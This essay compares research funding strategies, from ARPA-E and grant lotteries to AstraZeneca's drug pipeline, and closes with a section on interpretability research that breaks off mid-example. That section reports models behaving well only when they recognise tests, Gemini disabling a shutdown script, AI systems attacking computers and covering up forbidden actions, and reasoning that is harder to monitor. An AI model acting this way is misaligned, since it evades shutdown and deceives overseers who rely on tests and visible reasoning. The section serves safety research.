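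Cheap attempts are especially useful when a few successes are worth far more than the rest. Scherer simulated this with random dart throws at boards with 100 hidden payoffs, most small and a few very large. When each throw cost $4,000 or less, it was worth making at least 100, the most he tried. Someone with perfect aim would have needed only 29 throws at $4,000 each. When throws cost more, the best number was roughly 15 to 40, though the results varied a lot with luck. Scherer warns that an organisation which favours one broad technique will keep hitting the same part of the board.

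AI agents have made some kinds of research attempt very cheap. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMESCIENTIST*, built a system that decides how such agents should spend a fixed budget. One AI model writes alternative research plans and another carries them out. The system picks the next plan at random, but gives each tested plan a weight of

(average score of the plan and those developed from it)^(budget ÷ budget remaining)

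with the exponent limited to 10. Suppose that two plans have scores of 0.8 and 0.4. At the start, the system picks the better one 67% of the time. With half the budget left, this rises to 80%, and with a tenth left it is almost 100%. It explores early, when it can still use what it learns, and later concentrates on what has worked.

Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with AutoResearch, a program that keeps improving a single line of work. Both had the same budget of tokens, the pieces of text that AI models read and write.

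| Tasks | PrimeScientist: score | AutoResearch: score | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rediscovering 12 findings about AI | 0.774 | 0.702 | 13 against 27 |
| Eight programming and puzzle tasks | 0.482 | 0.443 | 10 against 17.5 |
| Six of those eight, repeated three times with a smaller model | 0.436 | 0.436 | 22 against 28 |

PrimeScientist's higher scores are weaker evidence than they look. AutoResearch did better on four of the 12 findings. On the programming and puzzle tasks, PrimeScientist's whole lead came from one task, and without that task the scores were 0.505 and 0.506. Each system also won two of four machine-learning competitions.

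PrimeScientist consistently made fewer attempts, but in one breakdown it spent 38% of its tokens on planning. In effect, it traded attempts for more careful choices, and on programming this worked about as well as trying more often. Fewer attempts would save money where each one needs an expensive experiment, a cost the token budget didn't include.

Yu and colleagues also kept the planner and changed only the rule for picking plans. Across eight tasks, their rule averaged 0.598, compared with 0.563 for always picking the best plan so far and 0.546 for picking at random. Random picking beat both other rules on two of the tasks, and each average is based on a single run per task. Planning also needs a large enough token budget to be useful. On a database task, PrimeScientist scored lower than AutoResearch with 250,000 tokens (0.42 against 0.52) but higher with a million (0.57 against 0.54).

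In the rediscovery tasks, the planner saw a score after each attempt for how closely the conclusions matched the published finding. Researchers on an open problem have no known answer to compare with, so each attempt would be a less reliable guide to what to try next.

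## What have funders tried, and what did it change?

Nobody can rerun ten years of medical research under a different funding rule, the way researchers can rerun an AI agent's tasks under a different planning rule. The evidence on funders therefore comes from comparing organisations that work differently, or one organisation before and after a reform. These comparisons are rough but useful, because each funding method depends on an assumption about what a funder can know in advance.

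### Backing people instead of projects

A funder that doubts it can judge projects may still trust a scientist's record. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US charity, appoints biomedical scientists and lets them choose what to work on. In the 1990s an appointment lasted five years, and HHMI usually renewed it at least once, even after a slow start. The standard NIH grant instead pays for a project the applicant described in advance. It usually lasts three to five years, and renewal depends on results.

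In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. After adjusting for differences in their earlier careers, they estimated that HHMI's support raised output by 39%, and output of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI's scientists were also 35% more likely to publish papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment, and they changed subject more often.

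We would expect people who take bigger risks to have more hits and more flops. The main weakness of the study is that HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random. Its committees may have recognised, from signs that don't appear in a publication record, people who were about to do exceptional work. HHMI also gave more money and asked for no preliminary results, so we can't tell whether the time, the freedom or the money made the difference.

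In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) tried to separate the effect of a grant's length from the effect of its size. They asked professors at the 150 US universities with the most research funding how a hypothetical grant of random size and length would change their work. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on those without tenure. The effects were small, as changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15 to 30% changed the share of researchers choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Because the grants were hypothetical, a scientist who could really stop applying for grants for seven years might behave differently.

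The professors cared much more about money than time. Myers and Tham describe the value of a grant of A dollars over D years as proportional to

A^0.8 × D^0.2

The median grant at these universities is $300,000 for three years. By this formula, a researcher would give up only about $21,000, or 7% of the grant, for a fourth year. Across all the grants in the survey, which went up to $2 million, researchers would give up an average of about $50,000 for an extra year. A funder that offers more time and less money, as NIH did with a new scheme in 2015, may therefore change who applies more than how researchers work.

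Franzoni and Veugelers report that winning a European Research Council grant made no clear difference to how novel senior scientists' work was. Early-career winners produced more novel work than rejected applicants, but part of that gap arose because rejection made the others more cautious. A funder that credits its grants with the whole gap therefore overstates their benefit, because some of the gap is harm done by its own rejections.

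### Managers who can cancel

The US Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The agency, now called DARPA, relies on about 100 programme managers, who join from universities, companies and other parts of government for three to five years. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes both DARPA and ARPA-E, the energy agency that Congress modelled on it, as flexible organisations in which each manager designs a programme, chooses the projects and steers them towards technical milestones. Such a funder doesn't need to know at the start which projects will work, but its managers have to recognise failure early.

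Under a new director from 2001, DARPA managers more often ended projects that missed a "go/no-go" milestone. During his tenure, the share of DARPA's money that went to academic researchers fell by half. The milestones may have contributed, since early-stage research is hard to fit to a timetable, but we can't attribute the whole fall to them because he was also moving the agency towards military applications.

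ARPA-E has let outsiders study its records. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that its staff often changed projects, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. They seldom cancelled projects, and by early 2014 had ended 18 of 362, according to Physics Today. Projects they shortened or cut produced fewer early results than others that ended up the same size. Staff may have picked the right ones to cut, but the cuts could also have disrupted the work.

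The managers also choose differently from a committee. In a separate analysis, Goldstein and Kearney found that the managers tended to fund proposals on which expert reviewers disagreed, and that doing so did not significantly reduce short-term performance.

It is harder to say whether all this leads to better technology. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 startups that won awards in 2010 with applicants that ARPA-E had encouraged but rejected, companies funded by another energy programme, and over a thousand other clean-energy startups. The winners went on to patent at about twice the rate of similar companies, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2 times. However, ARPA-E encourages patenting and may have picked companies that were likely to patent anyway.

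The winners had no detectable business advantage over similar startups, but the result is very uncertain because there were only 25 winners. They may have raised anywhere from 0.7 to 5.1 times as much venture capital as the similar startups. An ARPA-E spokesperson told Physics Today that the study also left out startups that came from university research.

The winners did better in business than the rejected applicants. But the rejected applicants were a weak comparison group, having raised only about a quarter as much venture capital as other startups of the same age, type and history. The same problem could affect a more recent evaluation by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Lowry (2026), in *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*, reports that companies with awards gained more patents and later funding than unsuccessful applicants did.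 If those applicants were also weaker than other companies in the field, the comparison makes the agency look more effective than it is.

*Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026) reports the evaluation's finding that ARPA-E has spent $4.2 billion on more than 1,700 projects since 2009, leading to at least 173 new companies that have raised $15.2 billion from private investors. Grist adds that other companies tried to copy the technology after about 40% of the grants. Some of the new companies would have found money without ARPA-E, but the totals don't show how many. ARPA-E also paid for the evaluation, and the National Academies disclosed that two committee members had conflicts of interest. One works with an investment firm that has invested in companies ARPA-E funded, and the other oversees staff who have ARPA-E funding.

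Azoulay and colleagues point out that an agency like ARPA-E exists to produce rare, enormous successes, and nobody can measure how often those happen in time to decide on next year's budget. If each project had a one-in-a-thousand chance of transforming an industry, there would still be an 18% chance that none of 1,700 projects did. At half that success rate, the chance of none would be 43%, so finding no great successes would be only weak evidence against ARPA-E.

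Missed milestones are more common and easier to learn from. The 2026 evaluation recommended that ARPA-E publish more of what it learned from projects that fell short.

Managers who are allowed to fund risky research may still choose to fund little of it. Between 1990 and 2006, the US National Science Foundation let programme directors make small grants for risky research without outside review. Franzoni and Veugelers say that evaluators judged the scheme highly successful, but that the directors routinely spent only a small part of the money available for it.

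### Drawing lots

Several funders have used lotteries to award some grants. Reviewers reject the weak proposals and sometimes pick a few outstanding ones to fund, then the funder draws lots among the rest. This requires very little foresight and fits the evidence that reviewers mostly agree on which proposals are poor but disagree on which are good.

A lottery might also save researchers time. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, cite a survey in which faculty at leading US universities spent 19% of their research time preparing grant proposals. They model a funding round as a contest that every applicant spends effort to enter but only some win.

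In their main example, ideas have values between 0.25 and 1, and good ones are rarer. A scientist whose idea is worth v can write a proposal of strength x at a cost of x²/v in lost research. She gets a third of that back because writing sharpens her thinking. Suppose that reviewers never make mistakes and fund a share p of all the scientists. The weakest winner then has an idea worth

v* = 1 − 0.75√p

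Competition pushes her to spend everything she stands to gain. Scientists with better ideas have to match the strength of her proposal, which costs them somewhat less. Working through the example gives these averages for each grant awarded:

| Share who win | Value of the research | Research lost to writing proposals | Research lost if a grant also brings prestige worth 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
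| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 1.02 |

As the funder accepts a smaller share of proposals, it gets better projects, but the effort spent on proposals rises faster. In the last column, scientists also want the grant for their careers, and when 15% or fewer of proposals are accepted, writing them displaces more research than the grants fund. Gross and Bergstrom chose the numbers for illustration, not from data. Still, NIH's special programmes for high-risk research accept only about 5% of applications, and the model gives its worst results at rates that low.

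Now suppose the funder lets 45% of the scientists qualify and draws a third of them at random, so 15% still win. The average value of a funded project falls from 0.81 to 0.66. But scientists put less effort into qualifying for a draw than for a certain grant, so the research lost per grant falls from 0.63 to 0.38. The net gain per grant rises from 0.18 to 0.28.

This saving appears only if applicants do less work. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional health research, by lottery since 2013. Liu and colleagues surveyed 126 applicants in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020). Of these, 63% supported the lottery and 25% opposed it, but most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications. This is evidence against the model's main benefit, though the survey relied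 on people's memories, and support was higher among those who had won.

Since 2021, the Swiss National Science Foundation has let its panels draw lots between proposals close to the funding line that they can't tell apart. Its researchers have proposed estimating a range of plausible ranks for each proposal and including in the draw only those whose range crosses the line. In 2022, the British Academy began awarding its small grants in the humanities and social sciences by lottery among all applications that reviewers considered good enough. It has since reported a wider spread of universities and ethnic backgrounds among the winners. The mix of applicants also changed, so the lottery may not explain all of the difference.

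None of these results concerns the quality of the research. In a review updated in January 2026, Franzoni and Veugelers say the effect of lotteries on breakthroughs is still being tested. They cite simulations in which lotteries sometimes reduced the penalty on novel proposals, as did "golden tickets", which let each panel member fund one proposal whatever the others think.

Lotteries could eventually show the effect of funding in a way that no other arrangement can, because winners and losers of a fair draw differ only by luck, so any later difference between them is due to the money. But citations to NIH grants vary so much that reliably detecting a 20% improvement would require about 1,500 winners and 1,500 losers. New Zealand's scheme makes a few dozen awards a year at most, so it would take decades to reach that number.

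### AstraZeneca's reasons to stop

Drug companies have more experience than most funders of stopping projects on purpose, and AstraZeneca has published an unusually full account. At its success rates between 2005 and 2010, only 4% of its candidate drugs would have got through phase 3. The company reviewed its failures and found that most projects that stopped before human trials did so because of safety problems. In phase 2, where a drug first has to show that it works, projects usually failed because the drug wasn't effective.

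From this review it drew up five questions, called the "5R" framework, which David Cook and colleagues at the company set out in *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014):

- **Right target:** is there strong evidence, ideally from human genetics, that the molecule the drug acts on helps cause the disease?
- **Right tissue:** does enough of the drug reach the part of the body where it has to work, and can the team measure its effect there?
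- **Right safety:** is there a wide enough gap between a useful dose and a harmful one?
- **Right patient:** can doctors identify the people most likely to benefit?
- **Right commercial potential:** will the drug be enough of an improvement on future treatments for anyone to pay for it?

The questions are useful because they turn vague doubts about a project into ones an experiment can settle, and a team can answer them, at least in part, before the most expensive trials. In AstraZeneca's own data, 73% of the projects with genetic evidence for their target were still active or had succeeded in phase 2, compared with 43% of those without it. The company found this pattern by looking back at projects whose outcomes it already knew, a method that can easily turn up patterns that don't last. But a 2024 study of drugs from across the industry, by Eric Minikel and colleagues, also found that drugs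 with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it.

Cook and his colleagues added a sixth requirement, the right culture. The company had set its teams targets for the number of candidates they moved forward, so a scientist who proved that her own project was hopeless hurt her results. A stopping rule does little good if the only people who know that a project is failing lose out by saying so. Under the new approach, managers were supposed to reward people for finding the truth early.

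Paul Morgan and colleagues, also at AstraZeneca, reported the results in *Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* (2018). The success rate from choosing a candidate drug to completing phase 3 was 19% in 2012 to 2016, up from 4% earlier. The industry's median in those years was about 6%.

That is a big improvement, but some of it may come from where the company starts counting. If a team applies the five questions before it names a candidate, it rejects weak molecules that would once have counted as failures. A company needs 100 candidates to get four drugs through phase 3 at a 4% success rate, but only 21 at 19%. If AstraZeneca had thrown out the worst 79 of every 100 candidates, its success rate would have risen to 19% without producing any more drugs, though it would still have saved a great deal of money on trials.

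The timing also limits how much the framework could have changed. Drugs usually take many years to go from candidate to the end of phase 3, so most of those that finished by 2016 must have been candidates before the framework existed. It could have affected decisions to continue them, but not the original choice of candidates.

Over the same period, the company also got a new chief executive (in 2012), closed research sites, cut the number of projects and diseases it worked on, and moved further into cancer and antibody drugs. It had started from an unusually bad period, so some recovery was likely whatever it did. Without a comparable company that made every change except the framework, nobody can say how much of the 15-point rise came from the five questions. The rejected molecules don't provide a comparison either, because the company didn't test whether they would have worked.

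Academic funders would find the framework hard to copy, because drug projects resemble one another and the drug industry has thousands of past failures to learn from. Franzoni and Veugelers note that funding in stages suits projects that can start small or test an idea quickly, but that much of natural science needs expensive equipment from the start.

### What it costs to change direction

Stopping a programme frees money at once, but it doesn't change its scientists' expertise. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers measured how reluctant scientists are to change topics. He studied cases where NIH invited applications on a topic it had chosen, and examined how the money on offer and the topic's similarity to scientists' earlier work related to who applied. He concluded that getting a scientist to work on even a slightly different topic takes a substantial amount of extra money.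 But the invitations also attracted more productive scientists than NIH's ordinary grants, and he thinks this may more than make up for the cost.

Scientists have good reason to be reluctant to change research direction. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill and colleagues, 2025) studied 26 million papers from 1970 to 2020 and measured how far each was from its authors' recent work by comparing the journals it cited with those they had cited before. Of the papers that stayed closest, 7.4% were in the top 5% for citations in their field and year, compared with only 2.2% of those that moved furthest. The penalty has grown over the past five decades and also appears in patents.

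People may change subject because their work is already going badly, which would exaggerate the penalty. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at scientists who had a reason to move because someone else had retracted a paper they were building on. These scientists also had less success the further they moved. Among scientists writing about COVID-19 in 2020, those who had moved further to do so were also less successful. Some of the penalty may be temporary, since novel papers take longer to become highly cited.

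If we take the figures at face value, moving to a distant topic cuts a scientist's chance of a highly cited paper by a factor of 3.4. A funder could still want the move if the new topic matters more than 3.4 times as much. The HHMI scientists changed topics more often than their peers and still had more highly cited papers. Secure funding may reduce the penalty for moving, or HHMI may be good at choosing people who can manage the change.

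Giving the same researchers more money without conditions is unlikely to lead them in new directions. In Myers and Tham's survey, researchers offered larger grants were more likely to say they would expand existing projects, while those offered smaller grants were more likely to choose work less related to their current projects. The differences were again small.

The length of a grant matters more when changing topic makes a scientist less productive at first. Suppose a scientist produces work worth 10 units a year on her old topic. On a better topic, she would produce 5 units a year for the first two years, while she learned it, and 15 a year after that. She would need four years to break even. Over a three-year grant, she would produce 25 units if she moved and 30 if she stayed, and reviewers would see only those three years when she applied for renewal.

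## Should interpretability research continue, and in what form?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain an AI model's behaviour by the computations inside it. Since 2025, two of the best-known teams in the field have changed direction partway through a programme, and researchers disagree about whether the teams were right. Nobody can judge these decisions with hindsight yet, because the outcome of the work is still unknown.

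### Taking a model apart

Engineers train a language model on a huge amount of text instead of writing the rules it follows. Training gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can tell just by looking at those numbers why it gives a particular answer. The most ambitious aim of interpretability research is to reverse-engineer the whole model, as a programmer might work out a program's source code from the file the computer runs. Researchers hoped that this would let them explain dangerous behaviour, and perhaps find it before it did harm.

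Interpretability researchers began with neurons, the units that make up a model. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, for every piece of text or image that the model processes. Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes a neuron in an early image model that detected cars, partly by the wheels underneath. But in language models, most neurons seemed to respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

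Suppose two neurons represent three concepts, "Paris", "anger" and "algebra", with the activations (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Neither neuron has a meaning by itself, because each responds to more than one concept. But if only one concept comes up at a time, the pair of activations identifies it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It converts a list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then tries to rebuild the original activations from the long list. Its training minimises

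squared error in the rebuilt activations + λ × sum of the entries in the long list

The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards using few entries, and λ sets the balance between them. In the example, the long list would ideally use three entries, one for each concept. Researchers call these entries features. They look at which texts activate a feature and give it a label, such as "genres of music that express discontent".

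Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, reports that its researchers found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. When they strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. They also traced a few "circuits", or chains of features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a feature for Dallas, then one for Texas, then one for Austin. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be at most 3% of them. He also expects there to be millions of circuits, of which researchers had found only a handful.

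### A goal for 2027

In the same essay, published in April 2025, Amodei gave Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years the field would produce a true "MRI for AI", a scan that finds a wide range of faults in even very advanced models.

The goal has a date but no probability, so it isn't a forecast. The bet is closer to one, and it points to some time between 2030 and 2035. Amodei also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. On his dates, the scan could arrive years after the AI that most needs scanning. He called this a race and wanted more people to join the field, though he thought partial progress would still help.

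His best evidence that the goal was within reach was an exercise at Anthropic. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help people find a problem when they know there is one.

### A test that sparse autoencoders lost

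A month before Amodei's essay, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published discouraging results. The team had tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting when someone is asking a chatbot for help with something harmful.

The simple way to detect harmful requests is with a linear probe, which gives each of the model's activations a weight and adds up the results. Researchers set the weights using examples labelled harmful or harmless. The team compared ordinary probes with probes that could use only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. Because these features are supposed to represent meaningful concepts, the team predicted that probes using them would rely less on accidental patterns and so work better on unfamiliar kinds of request.

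The prediction failed. Ordinary probes were almost perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A probe using a single autoencoder feature couldn't learn the training examples. A probe using about 20 features learned them and did well on similar requests, but it was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training autoencoders specially on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse on the rebuilt activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the information they needed. The team moved most of its effort elsewhere.

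This was a fair test of one use of sparse autoencoders, but that use favours probes, which anyone with many labelled examples can train directly. Sparse autoencoders should be most useful when nobody knows what to look for, and their record there is better. Researchers have used them to uncover a goal that others had hidden in a model, and to find signs that a model plans ahead.

### Two laboratories change direction

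In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues on the DeepMind team went further. They announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and would work on problems that mattered for the safety of advanced AI. Nanda had helped to found the field. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarized his view as that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

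The team's main complaint about its earlier work was that progress had been hard to judge. It had spent much of 2024 making autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately with fewer features, but nobody knew how accurate the reconstructions had to be or what a small improvement was worth. Each project now needs a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the goal that matters. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, including just reading what the model writes, and develop complicated ones only if those fail. They may also follow their curiosity for a fixed period. The team aims to know within two weeks whether an idea shows promise, and recommends extending the period at most once if no proxy task has emerged.

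Anthropic's tests had found no misbehaviour in a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers under Jack Lindsey at Anthropic subtracted a pattern associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, and the model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple method, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses that comparison to argue for proxy tasks.

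In the other example, DeepMind's Gemini sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused by having to both finish its task and allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown came first, it always complied, so they never had to look inside the model.

Nanda and colleagues know that proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that recognises only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", might get a perfect score and still miss every careful liar. They also accept that complete reverse-engineering might work with more time.

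Anthropic kept developing sparse autoencoders for longer, and its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a new version of them. But its researchers were also trying other tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI model turns activations into a written description and another tries to rebuild the activations from that description. The system helped the researchers check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and turned up cases where the model had registered that it was in a test but its output did not mention this. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported a better way to read off the concepts that a model uses in the middle of its reasoning.

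On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its priorities had changed too. The team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into parts, but over the past year it had moved towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic science (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

One of Lindsey's reasons is that the work is increasingly needed. AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know why. Reading a model's written reasoning was also becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an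 earlier model's. This matters for the Gemini example, where the simple method worked only because the model wrote down what it was doing.

Lindsey's announcement doesn't mean Anthropic has missed its 2027 goal. A team might learn to detect most problems without fully understanding the model, as a doctor can use a blood test without knowing how every cell works.

### The case against chasing results

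One reader of the DeepMind post objected that people who choose projects by their expected usefulness will miss the most important discoveries, because it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the greatest breakthroughs will be useful. Under that approach, the reader argued, Newton and Darwin would have had to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and could have considered only plans that would pay off within ten years. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements.

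People chose Newton and Darwin as examples after their work had succeeded, and they also chose the experts in the stories about flight and atomic power in hindsight. Perhaps most great discoveries had no obvious use in advance, but the same is surely true of most research that led nowhere. If so, the lack of an obvious use is hardly evidence either way. A funder shouldn't reject a programme for that reason alone or treat it as a point in the programme's favour.

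Nanda and his colleagues partly agree with the objection. They say that some of the field should do undirected work and that they disagree among themselves about how much. But they think there is already too much of it, because researchers enjoy it most.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, by the blogger yogesh, raises a different objection, that under the new approach interpretability has to compete for scores with methods that skip the extra effort of looking inside a model. The essay argues that the work that survives will be whatever raises the score, whether or not anybody understands the model better. It cites natural language autoencoders as work that fails on both counts. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description, and the AI model that writes the descriptions may make things up.

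The second worry is reasonable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reward descriptions for helping to rebuild the activations, which does not directly reward them for being true, so they confirmed their findings with other methods. Still, AI agents investigating a model with a deliberate flaw did better with the tool than without it, so it is too harsh to say that the tool fails on both counts.

That test also suggests that researchers can pursue high scores and understanding together. Finding a hidden goal is a measurable task that is hard to do without learning something about the model. The risk of scoring well without learning anything is greater for tasks such as using a probe to spot harmful requests. Lindsey's team seems to have found a compromise. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey uses measurable tasks to check a finding at the end but doesn't find them much help during the research.

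### Were the neurons ever tangled?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire who had helped discover the tangled neurons, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread them. He calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly and didn't need sparse autoencoders to untangle them.

The most famous tangled neuron, from the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. He and Chris Olah had also found a group of dog neurons that seemed to store information about cars for later use, which they took as a clear case of superposition. When he looked again, he found that nothing later in the model used the information that way, and he knows of no other example.

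He also retrained the image model with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% of those in the retrained model's last layer were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller models should have used the same neuron for unrelated things. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger model had several for different kinds.

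Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related ones, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the model, the tools and the standard all changed. He says his estimate depends on how strong an activation has to be before it counts and on what counts as one job. For example, he regards a neuron that responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" as having a single job that grew during training, but a stricter judge might count two.

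*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, includes several reactions to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it changed much. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far, and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

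Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A person may know what nearly every word in a legal code means without knowing what the law requires in a particular case. Similarly, to explain what a model does, researchers need to know how its neurons work together as well as what each one responds to.

Goodfire's follow-up paper tested how many neurons work together at once in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When the researchers kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer and switched off the rest, the model's average prediction error rose by just 2.9%. In a model with 40 layers, however, that would still leave 12,800 neurons to explain for a single token.

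inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the test to 23 models of different sizes, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the smallest needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest only 21.5%. But the largest has about 35 times as many neurons in total, so it needed about 20 times as many for each token. Larger models therefore look tidier as a percentage while giving researchers more to explain. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that outsiders can't check whether the findings apply to the leading companies' models, whose designs are secret, though at least some of them probably do.

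Goodfire also stands to gain if people believe the claim. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed buying the company or working with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This incentive is a reason to wait for other people to test the claim, though it doesn't make Cammarata wrong.

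### Which milestone?

Some of the disagreement disappears once people say which milestone they are forecasting. At least four are in play:

| Milestone | How to check it | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how a leading model works as a whole | No agreed test | Hilton puts current understanding below 0.01% |
| Reliably detect most of a model's problems | Hide known problems and count how many the auditors find | Auditors have found some hidden problems |
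| Beat simpler methods at a set task | Compare the scores | Sparse autoencoders lost to probes; natural language autoencoders won an auditing test |
| Help with a real safety check | Ask whether investigators would have got there without it | It helped with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 |

Someone could give the first milestone a 1% chance of being reached by 2030 and believe that the last one has already been reached. So Nanda and Lindsey need not disagree when Nanda thinks the ambitious vision is probably dead and Lindsey says the field has become more necessary.

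The 2027 goal, in the second row, will be hard to score. To know whether a tool detects most problems, we would need a list of all the problems, including the ones nobody has noticed. Testing auditors on deliberately planted flaws only partly solves this. If they found 18 out of 20, their true success rate on flaws of that kind could plausibly be from 68% to 99%, and flaws that arise by accident in training may be harder to find than planted ones. Nobody has said what "reliably" means either, or whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of the year.

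Anthropic has set a better milestone than this one for testing its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company's own method of finding ways round those safeguards had to do at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined by 1 January 2027. Anthropic promised a report comparing the two and said in advance that it had "moderate confidence" of success. In October it announced that it had met the goal. The company assessed its own result, and the comparison leaves room for judgement, but outsiders can at least see what it was trying to do and how confident it was.

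### One method or the whole aim?

The disappointing results from sparse autoencoders could be due to the tool itself, or they could mean that nobody will ever fully understand neural networks. How strongly researchers should believe the second explanation depends on how well they had expected the tool to work.

Suppose a funder thought that full understanding was possible with a chance of 40%, and that if it was possible, sparse autoencoders had a 30% chance of achieving it. When they fail, the chance that it is possible falls from 40% to

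(0.4 × 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 32%

If she had given the autoencoders an 80% chance of working, the same failure would lower her confidence in the aim to 12%. So the people who were most confident in the method should now be the most doubtful about the aim, unless they can explain what went wrong. A sceptic who had given the method a 5% chance would only go from 40% to 39%.

Cammarata's argument is an explanation of that kind. If neurons were never tangled, the autoencoders were built to solve a problem that didn't exist, and their failure is very little evidence about whether people can understand a model. Researchers would then have a good reason to return to their earlier approach, because they had abandoned it by mistake. This differs somewhat from Wu's model, in which researchers return because repeated failure suggests that the whole problem is hard.

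The calculation also wrongly treats the autoencoders as complete failures. It leaves out the possibility that every method so far has fallen short for the same reason. Researchers studying neurons, features and circuits have all assumed that a model's computation divides into parts that a person can label. If that is false, Cammarata's approach will have the same problem.

Another reader of the DeepMind post called the team's change of direction "entirely foreseeable", having left interpretability out of a list of important safety problems in 2021. This reader deserves some credit for taking that view early. But the forecast had no probability or date, so nobody can score it, and a team can change its mind without the research programme having failed.

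### Deadlines and the cost of moving

Unlike Newton, interpretability researchers may have a deadline. If AI becomes too powerful to control before anyone understands it, understanding it later may be of little use.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a team can spend seven years on an ambitious project with a 20% chance of a result worth 100. Or it can do seven one-year projects, each with a 50% chance of a result worth 4. A result counts only if it arrives before the deadline, which has the same chance of arriving every year:

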